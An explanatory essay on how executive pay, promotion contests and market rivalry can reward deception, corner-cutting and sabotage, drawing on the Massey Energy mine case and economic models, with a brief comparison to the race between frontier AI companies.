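# Why companies and markets reward bad conduct by powerful leaders, and what this suggests about AI races

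## How incentives and rivalry can reward harm

People who run companies can gain pay, promotion or market share from conduct that harms customers, workers, rivals or the company's own shareholders. Economists study this problem through theories of pay and competition, psychologists through experiments and research on personality, and scholars of law and accounting through the records of companies that regulators have caught. More recently, researchers have asked the same questions about companies competing to build advanced AI.

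### A coal company and its chief executive

Don Blankenship was chairman and chief executive of Massey Energy, which owned the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. On April 5, 2010, an explosion there killed 29 miners. Judge Wynn wrote in the federal appeals court's opinion, *US v. Donald Blankenship* (2017), that inspectors had found 549 violations at the mine in 2009 alone. Many involved poor ventilation or a build-up of combustible material, both of which contributed to the explosion. Blankenship received daily reports of the citations. The manager in charge of the mine testified that Blankenship had told him it was "cheaper to break the safety laws and pay the fines" than to obey them. A jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to violate mine safety laws, and he received the maximum sentence of a year in prison and a $250,000 fine. The conviction explicitly did not concern the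 explosion, according to Mother Jones' *Notorious Coal Baron Don Blankenship Sentenced to a Year in Prison* (2016), so it does not establish that his orders caused the deaths.

Regulators proposed $12.9 million in safety fines against the whole company in 2009, and Massey appealed three-quarters of them, according to WVIA's *Massey CEO's Pay Soared As Mine Concerns Grew* (2010), an NPR report. The proposed fines were less than Blankenship's pay that year, which was $17.8 million. An FBI agent testified at the trial that $15.4 million of his 2009 pay depended on coal production, the share price and profits, Marra reported for West Virginia's public broadcaster in *Government Set to Wrap Case Against Blankenship*.

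Massey Energy's *Definitive Proxy Statement* for 2010, the document that a US company sends shareholders before its annual meeting, gives the formula for Blankenship's annual bonus, a smaller part of his total pay. Earnings, tons of coal and fulfilment of contracts each carried 15 percent of the weight, and a fall in the rate of injuries that led to lost workdays carried 10 percent. The formula gave no weight to violations of safety law. In the year that inspectors found the 549 violations, the injury rate fell by 13.9 percent, well above the 2 percent needed for the maximum payment on that measure. However, the formula did not reward everything Blankenship pushed for, because he missed the lowest target for tons of coal.

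Economists would describe the shareholders here as principals and Blankenship as their agent, someone to whom they delegate work but whose interests and information differ from their own. Shareholders cannot constantly watch a chief executive, so they pay for results. Massey Energy defended its bonuses by saying they aligned executives' financial interests with those of stockholders. That alignment did nothing for the miners, whose danger was largely an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Miners do accept some risk in return for wages, but it was Blankenship who ordered the reopening of a section of the mine that lacked a legal airway.

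### Contests, races and two games

Massey also had competitors. In a contest, people or firms spend resources to win a prize that depends on how they do relative to others, and the losers do not get their spending back. Elections, promotions and lawsuits are all contests. The prize spread is the difference between what the winner and the losers receive, and a wider spread gives everyone more reason to spend. A race is a contest in which much of the reward goes to whoever finishes first, as when two laboratories want the same patent. Coal mining is hardly a race, since the second-cheapest producer still sells its coal.

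Game theorists use two simple games to describe how rivals affect each other. Suppose companies A and B each choose either to hold back, by paying for full safety, or to cut corners. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers come from *The Stag Hunt* (2001), a lecture by the philosopher Brian Skyrms.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B cuts corners |
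|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A cuts corners | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by cutting corners and 3 by holding back. If B cuts corners, A gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by holding back. So A cuts corners either way, B reasons the same way, and both end with 2 when they could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of the payoffs rather than their exact values: defecting alone is best, then joint cooperation, then joint defection, and cooperating alone is worst.

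Stag hunt:

| | B holds back | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A cuts corners | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a deer only by working together, while any of them can leave to chase a hare. Here A wants to hold back if B does, but has to trust that B will. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* to A and cutting corners is worth 3, so A needs to be more than 75 percent sure that B will hold back. At even odds, a cautious company cuts corners, although both companies would prefer that neither did.

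The same act can belong to a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on the circumstances. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, imagined two men in a rowboat. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone goes in circles, and they face a stag hunt. If each man has a pair of oars and no strong reason to get home, each would rather let the other row, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If they have two pairs of oars and a hot dinner waiting across the lake, each would row whatever the other did, and there is no problem to solve.

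Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that after every round there is a 60 percent chance of another, and that each company either always cuts corners or holds back until its rival cuts corners and then retaliates for good. Two companies that hold back each get 3 per round, for an expected total of 3 / (1 − 0.6) = 7.5. A company that always cuts corners against a retaliator gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 7. Two companies that always cut corners expect 5 each, and a company that starts by holding back against one of them expects 4. So holding back is now the best reply to a rival that holds back. With these payoffs, that is true only if the chance of another round is above one half. A race weakens the threat of retaliation, because there may be no later round once a company has won.

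The payoffs in these tables cover only the companies, not miners or customers. Two firms can cooperate in ways that harm everyone else, and a firm with no rivals can find it cheaper to pay fines than to avoid them.

### Deception, corner-cutting and sabotage

Discussions of corporate wrongdoing often lump together very different kinds of conduct. An executive who inflates reported profits to earn a bigger bonus deceives the shareholders they are supposed to serve. Because this harms the shareholders, they have good reason to stop it, and better monitoring on their behalf should help.

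Corner-cutting means compromising on safety, honesty or legal compliance to gain speed or sales. When this harms outsiders, shareholders may profit and may prefer not to know about the harm. Tying an executive's wealth more closely to shareholders' wealth is a sensible remedy for deception, but it can make corner-cutting worse.

Sabotage means spending effort or money to lower a rival's performance and so improve one's own chance of winning. An athlete who takes drugs to improve his own performance is cheating, but he isn't sabotaging anyone. In the 1890s John H. Patterson, who owned the National Cash Register Company, employed salesmen to follow his competitors' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling their orders. This sold none of his own machines by itself. Sabotage helps the saboteur only where a rival's loss improves his own position, so it is tied to contests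 in a way that cheating is not.

The charges against Blankenship show why the distinction matters. Prosecutors accused him of conspiring to break safety rules, committing securities fraud, and making false statements to the US financial regulator about Massey's safety compliance. The jury convicted him of the safety conspiracy but acquitted him of deceiving investors. Still, corner-cutting that benefits shareholders for years can cost them a great deal once it comes to light. After the explosion, a shareholder group sued Blankenship and the board, alleging that they had consciously failed to make the company obey safety law.

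### Pay, rivalry and selection

One possible explanation for a leader's harmful conduct is that his pay rewards it. If so, the same manager should behave worse when more of his income depends on output or the share price, even in a company with no close competitor. The harm should be concentrated in whatever his contract doesn't measure, and rewriting the contract should reduce it even if nothing about the market changes.

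Another explanation is that competition forces leaders to behave badly. If so, misconduct should grow as competitors get closer or the gap between the winner's and losers' rewards widens, and even leaders on fixed salaries should engage in it. Replacing the chief executive would achieve little, because the successor would face the same pressure. We would also expect leaders to welcome a rule that binds every competitor, whereas a manager who simply profits from the harm would have no reason to want one.

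Another possible explanation is that the people who rise are those willing to behave badly. Boards promote people for results, and results are easier to get for someone with few scruples. If this is right, leaders should differ from other people before they are promoted. Their bad conduct should follow them from one company to the next, and a new leader should change a company's conduct even when pay and competition stay the same. Alternatively, power itself may change people, in which case the difference should appear only after they gain it.

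These explanations can all be true at once, and they reinforce each other. A board that fears its rivals may write a steeper contract, which may attract people who care little about risk to others. Rivalry alone explains little at Massey, because other mines also had to compete for customers, yet federal regulators reported repeated serious violations at Upper Big Branch at 19 times the national rate, according to WVIA. Pay and selection are much harder to separate, because a leader who helps write his own incentives partly chooses the pressure he is under. Blankenship's lawyer pointed out that a board committee set his pay, and board minutes recorded help from an outside consultant. But a former Massey executive testified that Blankenship was heavily involved in writing and negotiating the package every year, as Marra reported.

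### Why people compare firms with AI races

A handful of frontier AI companies, meaning those that build the most capable general AI models of their time, are trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. The prize for getting there first could be enormous. Quartz reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) describes how the leaders of these companies warn of catastrophe while they compete to make the technology more powerful. This appears to be a race with a very wide prize spread and a very large externality. If the companies are in a stag hunt, credible assurance that the others will slow down might be enough to get each of them to slow down too. In a prisoner's dilemma,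 each company would still do better by pressing on, so someone would have to enforce an agreement to slow down.

### What each kind of evidence can show

With the payoffs above, restraint becomes possible when the chance of another round exceeds one half. This follows from the model's assumptions, but algebra cannot establish whether the payoffs in coal or AI resemble those in the model, or whether executives reason this way.

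Experiments can test this reasoning. By randomly assigning people to different pay schemes or numbers of rivals, researchers can tell what caused a difference in behaviour, which is difficult to do with real companies. But the game people play in the laboratory may differ from the one in the theory. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. Equilibrium theory predicted that the players would defect every time, but they did not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash replied that a hundred linked rounds were a different game from a single one, and that the result did not show it would be irrational to defect in a single round. Laboratory games differ even more from decisions in a boardroom. Stakes are usually small and sessions short, and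 nobody can randomly assign a twenty-year climb to the top of a company, so experiments are better suited to testing the effects of pay and rivalry than those of selection.

Company records cover real executives with real money at stake, often in thousands of firms, but boards do not assign contracts at random. If firms with generous stock options commit more fraud, the options may have caused it, or reckless boards may have chosen both the options and the executive. The records also include only detected misconduct, and sabotage outside sport rarely leaves a record. Findings depend heavily on which measure a researcher picks. Massey's rate of lost-time injuries was better than the industry average in 17 of 19 years, while inspectors were citing its mines thousands of times. Blankenship's 2009 pay rose by $6.8 million according to the company's filing but fell by 12.3 percent under the Associated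 Press's formula.

Case reports are the best source on what leaders knew and how they decided, because they can include evidence that statistical studies don't turn up. In 2017 the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* described a recording, made by Blankenship, in which he said that a safety official's written warning would be a terrible document to have to disclose if there were a fatal accident. But court documents have their own slant. Wynn recited the evidence in the light most favourable to the government, as is usual after a conviction. The mine manager who supplied the line about fines also testified that he had not conspired with Blankenship, and that prosecutors had threatened to charge him if he did not appear before the grand jury. A later appeal, the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Blankenship* (2021), dealt with documents that prosecutors should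 have given the defence before trial but did not. Case reports are also selective. Investigators went through Massey's files because 29 people had died, and nobody did the same for companies whose executives had similar contracts and kept their mines safe.

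## Theory of pay, promotion and harm to rivals

### Delegation and agency costs

Suppose a founder runs a company and owns all of it. Leasing a private jet would cost the company $100,000 a year and give her pleasure she values at $20,000. She does not lease it, because she would bear the whole cost. After she sells 90 percent of the shares, her share of the cost falls to $10,000, and she leases the jet. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) used this kind of reasoning to explain how corporations raise money and why managers accept supervision. In the paper's example, a manager who owns 95 percent of the stock spends company money on comforts until another dollar's worth would give him no more satisfaction than 95 cents in cash.

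Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on guaranteeing good behaviour, and the remaining loss from the agent's decisions that do not serve the principal best. Jets and thick carpets are the easiest examples of such losses, but they thought a larger loss probably arises because a manager with a small stake in the firm has less reason to take the trouble to find profitable new ventures.

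Investors who expect the founder to buy the jet will offer less for the shares. Jensen and Meckling proved that if investors predict her behaviour correctly, the whole fall in the company's value comes out of her own wealth. She therefore has reason to hire independent auditors and accept limits on her spending before anyone forces her to. The share price protects miners much less, because danger to them lowers it only to the extent that investors expect the company to pay for it in fines, lawsuits or higher wages. A manager who endangers miners and passes all the extra profit on to shareholders imposes no agency cost on those shareholders.

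Jensen and Meckling's argument does not involve competitors. They held that a manager who owns only part of a company falls short of maximising its value, whether or not its markets are competitive.

### Paying for what the principal can measure

A principal can only reward what he can observe, and managers often reward the wrong thing. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. It judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained only when they were underpaid, so new employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr also lists managers who hope for quality but reward staff for shipping defective goods on schedule, and managers who hope to hear bad news early but reward good news whether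 or not it is true.

Kerr blamed these failures partly on a fascination with simple, countable standards. He also blamed hypocrisy, since some principals get exactly the behaviour they want while claiming to want something else. Massey Energy's bonus formula gave no weight to safety violations, but we cannot tell from the formula alone whether this was an oversight or indifference.

Most of Kerr's evidence consists of well-chosen anecdotes. In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists earned $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incompetent and $125 for finding them competent. Of the 598 proceedings begun and completed in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. The fees look like a bad incentive, but Kerr gave no comparison with a county that paid a flat fee, so we don't know how many of the 570 would have received the same verdict anyway.

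Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how strong a bonus should be when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them. One example was a teacher whose school can test basic skills but not curiosity. The same mathematics applies to a mine manager who divides his effort between production, *t*₁, and safety, *t*₂. The owner observes *x* = *t*₁ + *ε*, where *ε* is a random error with variance *σ*², and pays a salary plus a bonus of *α* for each unit of *x*. The owner's benefit is *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂), and the manager's personal cost of effort is *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂).

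Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the value to the owner of one more unit of effort on each task. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the manager does more of it, and *C*₁₂ describes how much extra work on one task raises the cost of extra work on the other. The manager's aversion to risk is *r*. As long as he does some of both tasks, the best bonus rate is:

*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

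The denominator reflects the usual reason for weak bonuses. When measured output depends heavily on luck, a bonus makes a cautious manager bear risk, and he wants compensation for it. The subtraction in the numerator is new. Each extra unit of production effort displaces *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ units of safety effort, and the owner should deduct the value of that lost safety effort.

Suppose *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are 1, *C*₁₂ is one half, the manager does not mind risk, and a unit of production effort is worth 10 to the owner. If a unit of safety effort is worth 20 to the owner, the best bonus rate for production is 10 − 20/2 = 0, so the owner should pay a plain salary even though he could measure production.

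Suppose safety is still worth 20 in total, but 15 of it goes to the miners and only 5 to the owner. The owner's best bonus rate rises to 7.5. Compared with a plain salary, this bonus leads the manager to put 10 more units of effort into production and 5 fewer into safety, at an extra personal cost of 37.5. The owner and manager together gain 100 from production, lose 25 from reduced safety and bear the 37.5, which leaves them 37.5 better off. Once we count the miners, the loss from reduced safety is 100, and everyone together is 37.5 worse off. The owner did not choose this contract by mistake, since it is the best one for himself and his manager.

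This example works only if the manager does at least 5 units of safety work for his salary alone. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that people get some pleasure from work, up to a limit. If nobody did any safety work without a bonus for it, a production bonus would have no safety work to displace.

In a more extreme case, they considered a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not how careful he is, and the job is worthless without care. If the builder finds both kinds of work equally tiring, any bonus for punctuality makes him stop taking care altogether, so a fixed fee is best. They also suggested dividing jobs so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another, with weaker bonuses, does the rest. A mine could make an inspector on a fixed salary responsible for safety. This division is harder at the top of a company, because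 somebody there has to decide how much money production and safety each get.

Evidence from fast-food restaurants fits the theory. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, kept at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that a strong sales bonus would tempt a salaried manager to neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that belongs to someone else. But they thought their model best fitted pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. A chief executive's pay can depend on decisions whose results take a decade to appear.

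### Why options reward gambling

Giving managers shares makes them care about the company's value. Many boards also grant stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed strike price. An option pays the difference if the share price ends above the strike price, and nothing if it ends below.

Suppose a manager holds an option with a strike price of 100. A safe plan would leave the share price at exactly 100, so the option would pay nothing. A risky plan would take the price to either 140 or 40 with equal chances, so the option would pay either 40 or nothing. Under the risky plan, the manager would gain 20 per option on average, while shareholders would lose 10 per share on average because the expected share price is 90.

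If the manager also owns shares, he bears part of any loss. If he cares only about his average payoff, he will prefer the risky plan when he has more than one option for every two shares. The temptation to gamble is strongest when the strike price is near the current share price, or above it but low enough that the share price could plausibly pass it. With a strike price of 30, the option pays 70 under the safe plan and an average of 60 under the risky one, so by gambling he loses an average of 10 per option, the same as a shareholder loses per share.

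Skipping maintenance is also a gamble, but it usually pays off. Suppose it has a 95 percent chance of raising the share price from 100 to 104 and a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster that cuts it to 10. The expected price falls to 99.3, but the option with a strike price of 100 now pays 3.8 on average. Shareholders lose on average too, and these figures leave out any deaths in the disaster.

Boards still have a sensible reason to grant options. Shareholders can spread their money across many companies, while a manager has his career and much of his wealth in one, so he may turn down risks that they would like him to take. But options make harmful risks, such as neglecting a ventilation system, more attractive to him as well as useful ones, such as funding a promising research project. Researchers measure this incentive with vega, the amount by which an executive's wealth rises when the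 share price becomes more volatile, and some have compared vega with companies' records of misconduct.

### Promotion as a prize

A vice-president's salary may triple on the day he becomes president, even though his skills are about the same as the day before. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, explained the raise as a prize. The salary can be worth paying even if it exceeds the value of what he produces as president, because it makes everyone who hopes to become president work harder.

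In their model two workers compete. Each produces an amount that depends on his investment in skill, *μ*, and on luck, and whoever produces more gets the higher salary *W*₁ while the other gets *W*₂. When the workers are equally able, each chooses *μ* so that:

*C*′(*μ*) = (*W*₁ − *W*₂)*g*(0)

The left side is the cost of one more unit of investment. On the right, *g*(0) is how much that unit raises a worker's chance of winning when the two workers are level. So effort depends on the prize spread. Raising both salaries by the same amount does not increase effort, although it may persuade more people to enter. If luck matters a lot, *g*(0) is small and the employer needs a wider spread to get the same effort. We would therefore expect very large prizes for top executives, whose contribution is hard to separate from luck.

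Lazear and Rosen showed that, for workers who don't mind risk, such a contest can produce the same effort as paying each worker the full value of his output. It can also be cheaper to run, since seeing who did better is often easier than measuring how much each person produced. But workers in the model could not interfere with each other. Each made his investment early in life, without knowing whom he would face.

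Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom's point about unmeasured tasks applies to promotion contests too, because output usually has several dimensions and an employer must decide how to rank people on all of them. Dye (1984) made this criticism of contests in *The Trouble with Tournaments*. Candidates in a real company may work side by side, and Dye also warned that they might collude to work less. Economists were beginning to consider sabotage between candidates as well. Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, traced an early observation about it to Barry Nalebuff and Joseph Stiglitz in 1983, and later writers also credit Dye with an early treatment. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, then showed that when employees' rewards depend on comparison with their colleagues, an employer can gain by narrowing pay differences, because this reduces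 uncooperative behaviour.

Sabotage at work can be as subtle as failing to pass on useful information, or much more blatant. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) repeats a story from the magazine editor John Dvorak about a friend who won a promotion after breaking into the office messaging system, reading everyone's memos, sabotaging shared software and altering colleagues' appointments. The story is hearsay, but sabotage like this might have led the friend's employer to mistake him for the best candidate.

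### A model of sabotage

Two equally able managers, A and B, compete for one promotion. A chooses how much productive effort to make and how much to sabotage B. Each unit of effort raises A's output by one unit, and each unit of sabotage lowers B's by one. Luck also raises or lowers each manager's output, and the manager with the higher output wins the promotion. Since only the difference between the two outputs matters, a unit of sabotage raises A's chance of winning as much as a unit of effort does.

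Let the prize spread be 100, and let each unit of either kind raise the chance of winning by 0.05. Suppose effort costs A *e*²/2 and sabotage costs *s*², which might include the risk of getting caught. With *P* for the chance of winning, and a loser's prize of zero, A wants to maximise:

100*P* − *e*²/2 − *s*²

One more unit of either activity brings an expected gain of 0.05 × 100 = 5. Another unit of effort costs *e*, so A stops at *e* = 5. Another unit of sabotage costs 2*s*, so A stops at *s* = 2.5. B makes the same choices, and each produces 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 units. If the prize spread doubles to 200, the gain from another unit doubles to 10, effort rises to 10 and sabotage to 5.

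Despite all this sabotage, each manager still wins half the time. The next table compares using 2.5 units of sabotage with using none, with effort held at 5 and the prize spread at 100. Each cell gives A's expected payoff first.

| | B does not sabotage | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| A does not sabotage | 37.5, 37.5 | 25, 43.75 |
| A sabotages | 43.75, 25 | 31.25, 31.25 |

The managers are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both should welcome an employer who reliably punishes sabotage, even though either would sabotage the other without that punishment.

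The employer may feel differently about the prize. In this example, doubling the spread raises each manager's output from 2.5 to 5, which gives her a reason to tolerate the sabotage. But if the managers are already working as hard as they can, at 5 units of effort, doubling the spread still doubles sabotage to 5, and output falls from 2.5 to zero.

A larger prize also lowers a company's total output when the extra sabotage destroys more than the extra effort produces. This can happen when sabotage damages the company more than the rival's ranking. For example, hiding a customer's complaint from a colleague may lower his score by one unit but the company's output by three, because the customer leaves. With the original costs, effort rises by two units for every one-unit rise in sabotage, so a larger prize reduces total output whenever each unit of sabotage destroys more than two units of output.

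Theorists disagree about how often that happens, largely because they assume different costs. In Lazear's model, effort and sabotage both rise with the prize. In Amegashie's two-stage model, a larger prize increases productive effort up to a certain point, and after that increases only sabotage. In Kong-Pin Chen's model, a larger prize raises effort and does not change sabotage, but this depends on a special assumption that costs and damage rise linearly. An employer cannot tell from the mathematics which model fits her office. Amegashie reported that sabotage increased with the prize spread in most laboratory experiments.

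Narrowing the gap between winners' and losers' prizes reduces effort as well as sabotage, so it is not always better. Amegashie noted that total output may rise or fall. A narrower gap is most likely to help in organisations where people already do a lot of damage to each other. Lazear also thought that if people are promoted for beating their rivals, aggressive people will come to fill the upper ranks. An employer might then do better to pay senior managers for their own results than for beating each other.

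### Why it can be dangerous to lead

In a contest with three or more people, anyone who wants to sabotage a rival has to choose which one. Suppose Carla is competing for a job with Ann, who is far ahead, and Ben, who is about level with Carla. Sabotaging Ben would barely help Carla, because Ann would still win, but sabotaging Ann might get Carla the job. Münster proved that, under fairly general conditions, every contestant directs at least as much sabotage at a rival with higher expected output as at a weaker one.

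Sabotage can remove most of the advantage of being good at the job. In the simplest version of Münster's model, the damage is proportional to the sabotage, and each person's costs depend only on the total amount of sabotage he does. If everyone sabotages everyone else, all the contestants must end up with the same chance of winning. Otherwise someone could gain by moving a little sabotage from a weaker rival to a stronger one. Münster found that in a contest between three people, one could have costs up to two and a half times as high as each of the others' and still win a third of the time.

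The most able managers may then decide not to compete. Consider a contest with the same gain of 5 for each unit of effort. An able manager with effort costs of *e*²/2 does 5 units of work, at a cost of 12.5. A less able manager with effort costs of *e*² does 2.5 units, at a cost of 6.25. If sabotage has evened out their chances, the able manager bears twice the cost for the same chance of promotion. She may leave if she has a decent alternative elsewhere. Münster showed that in some cases only the least able want to enter, so the contest is certain to promote one of them. An employer can prevent this by paying everyone a fixed sum to take part, but this overpays the weaker contestants.

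These results depend on contestants knowing each other's abilities and not differing too much. If one person is far better than the rest, she may still be the most likely to win even if everyone sabotages her. In Chen's model, where each further attack on the same person does less damage, the strongest contestant may not be the main target. When Carla damages Ann, Ben benefits too, so each person would rather leave the sabotage to someone else. Kai Konrad showed that this discourages sabotage in large contests. We should therefore expect more sabotage among three candidates for chief executive than among three hundred applicants for a junior post.

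A contest with several rounds gives people a reason to hide their strength. In one example, three managers each have 2.5 units of sabotage to use in the final round. If they start level and each splits it evenly between the other two, each suffers 2.5 units of damage and nobody gains an advantage. But if one starts the round 4 units ahead, and the other two direct all their sabotage at her, she suffers 5 units of damage, while her own sabotage, split evenly, does 1.25 units of damage to each of them. Her lead shrinks from 4 units to 0.25. If she had expected this, she would have worked less in the first round or kept quiet about what she had achieved.

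Oliver Gürtler and Münster found this effect in a formal model. One remedy is for the employer to keep early results secret, and another is to keep the candidates apart. Before its break-up, the American telephone company AT&T usually chose its president from its subsidiaries rather than from head office, where rivals for the job seemed to undermine each other more, according to Amegashie. Hiring from outside works similarly, because it is hard to sabotage a candidate who doesn't work at the company yet.

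### Raising rivals' costs

Companies can do the same things to each other. Jensen and Meckling warned against treating a company as if it had one set of aims, because its conduct results from many contracts between people who want different things. A manager might attack a rival company, for example, because it helps him win a promotion. For simplicity, though, we can assume that managers just want to increase profits.

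The traditional way to hurt a competitor is to sell below cost until it leaves the market. This is expensive because the attacker loses money first and recovers it only if the competitor leaves and nobody replaces it. Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that a company can often do better by making it more expensive for its rivals to do business. Even if the rivals don't go bankrupt, their higher costs make them produce less or charge more, so the company can raise its own price straight away.

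Suppose a large company makes a product for 60 per unit, while its small competitors spend 90 and sell at that price. The large company also charges 90 and earns 30 per unit. It then lobbies for a rule that adds 5 to its own costs and 20 to its competitors' costs. The market price rises to 110, and the large company now earns 45 per unit. It could lose almost a third of its sales and still make more profit than before. Customers pay 20 more, and every producer uses more resources to make the same thing.

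In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1965, a small coal company accused the miners' union and the large mining companies of agreeing to impose high wages on the whole industry. The large companies had more machinery and needed fewer miners per ton of coal, so a wage rise would hurt them less than their smaller rivals. National Cash Register's salesmen used cruder methods against competitors.

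This theory makes it harder to interpret a company's support for regulation. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome a safety rule that bound its competitors too. So would a company that could meet the rule cheaply and hoped its competitors could not. The rule might save lives whatever the company's motive.

### Buying a rival's product to end it

A company can also deal with a future competitor by buying it. Suppose a drug company earns 100 from an existing medicine. A start-up is developing an alternative that would cost another 20 to finish. The alternative would then earn 40 and reduce the older company's earnings to 50. The project is worth 40 − 20 = 20 to the start-up.

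If the older company owned both drugs, they would earn 110 together, only 10 more than the old one earns alone. That does not cover the remaining cost of 20 to finish the new one. But buying the start-up and abandoning its drug would prevent a loss of 50, so both companies gain from a deal at any price between 20 and 50. Patients lose a new treatment and the lower prices that competition would have brought.

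In *Killer Acquisitions*, Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma (2021) looked for pharmaceutical acquisitions made to stop a competing product. They compared acquired drug projects that overlapped with the buyer's existing products with acquired projects that did not. Buyers were less likely to continue developing the overlapping drugs, especially when they faced little competition or had a long time left on their patents. The researchers used this difference to estimate that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in their sample were "killer acquisitions". Acquisitions of overlapping projects were also unusually common just below the size at which companies had to notify US competition authorities.

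The estimate depends on comparing overlapping projects with other projects. A buyer might drop an overlapping drug because it already knows enough about the disease to see that the drug will fail, although this would not easily explain why deals cluster just below the notification threshold. Even if the estimate is right, more than nine in ten acquisitions had some other purpose. The result is also specific to pharmaceuticals, where patents are unusually strong and researchers can follow a product through each stage of development.

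Unlike most victims of sabotage, the start-up's owners agree to the deal and profit from it, but the people who would have used the drug have no say. The owners may even have started the business because they hoped to sell it to a large company.

### How this differs from ordinary competition

A company that invents a better product takes customers from its rivals and may put them out of business. In the contest between A and B, a unit of effort reduced the opponent's chance of winning by the same amount as a unit of sabotage, so harm to the rival cannot explain why sabotage is objectionable. Intent is not a good guide either, since almost everyone who improves a product hopes to beat a competitor.

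A more useful test is whether the act would still be profitable if it did not change the rival's product, the rival's costs or the information customers have. A cheaper or better cash register passes, because it attracts buyers even when competing machines are as good as before. Persuading customers to cancel their orders for those machines fails. Buying a new drug in order to abandon it also fails, because no company would pay for that unless the drug threatened something it already sold.

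This test works poorly for truthful criticism. The soup maker Progresso once pointed out in advertisements that its rival Campbell's sold 95 soups containing the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate, and Campbell's soup sales in the United States fell by 4 to 5 percent. The advertisements worked by damaging a competitor, so they count as sabotage in the economists' sense. But they helped customers who wanted to avoid the ingredient. If a company is deceiving its customers, a rival who exposes it may help them considerably, even when his only motive is to take its business.

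## Theory of whether market competition lowers ethical standards

### Why competition might spread bad conduct

Companies that never interfere with each other can still lower each other's standards if decent conduct costs money. Suppose a shoemaker refuses to employ children because he thinks it is wrong. His competitors hire children, save on wages and cut their prices. He has to cut his own price to keep his customers, so his income falls and he has less to spend on everything he values, including the higher wages he pays to avoid employing children.

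In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) argued that competition helps spread many practices that people blame on greed. He treated ethical conduct as a normal good, meaning that people choose less of it when their income falls. For example, if competition leaves a shoemaker with no profit to spare, he must use cheaper child labor or close.

Bribery spreads in the same way when it cuts costs. An importer who bribes a customs official to reduce his tariff can undercut honest importers, and neither he nor the official has any reason to tell the police. If an official instead demands a bribe on top of the normal fee for a permit, the applicant's costs go up and he has reason to complain. Shleifer thought this second kind of bribery persists partly because senior officials in some countries auction off jobs, and honest candidates can't afford them. Basu's *When Competition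 Corrupts* models companies that cut their costs through corruption, for example by paying a bribe to avoid installing environmental safeguards. In the model, these companies drive out honest ones once the market becomes competitive enough.

Shleifer also applied the argument to inflated earnings. During a stock market bubble, a company with an overvalued share price can raise money cheaply and use its shares to buy other companies, while one that reports its earnings honestly may become a takeover target. Shareholders who sell before the bubble bursts also gain, at the expense of whoever buys their shares. Shareholders may therefore compete to hire executives who are good at inflating the price.

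These examples show how competition could lower standards, but Shleifer did not compare more competitive markets with less competitive ones. He also cautioned that stopping a practice might not always help, since a child who loses a job may go hungry. He expected moral pressure to work best on companies with profits to spare, such as Nike, and doubted that governments with weak enforcement could do much. Yet he thought competition would improve conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer and people with more money are willing to pay more for ethical behaviour.

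### The replacement argument

A scientist who develops chemical weapons might admit that it would be better if his country did no such research, but add that if he refused, someone else would do it. The philosopher Jonathan Glover used this example in a paper on such excuses, which also appeared in Polish (Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*). Arms dealers and doctors who overprescribe drugs can say much the same. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, a paper that appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024, identified three premises behind this replacement argument:

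1. Suppliers care about ethics, but in a competitive market they cannot act on that concern without losing customers.
2. They care about what ultimately happens, rather than about keeping their own hands clean.
3. Buyers favour suppliers who behave unethically.

If a doctor refuses to give opioids to patients who would become addicted, the patients go to a more lenient doctor, and the first doctor loses income without helping anyone.

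Buyers might favour unethical suppliers for several reasons. An official who awards a contract may want a bribe, while the public bears the cost. A patient may want relief now and regret it later. Other buyers don't know about a product's flaws, so a seller who hides them sells more.

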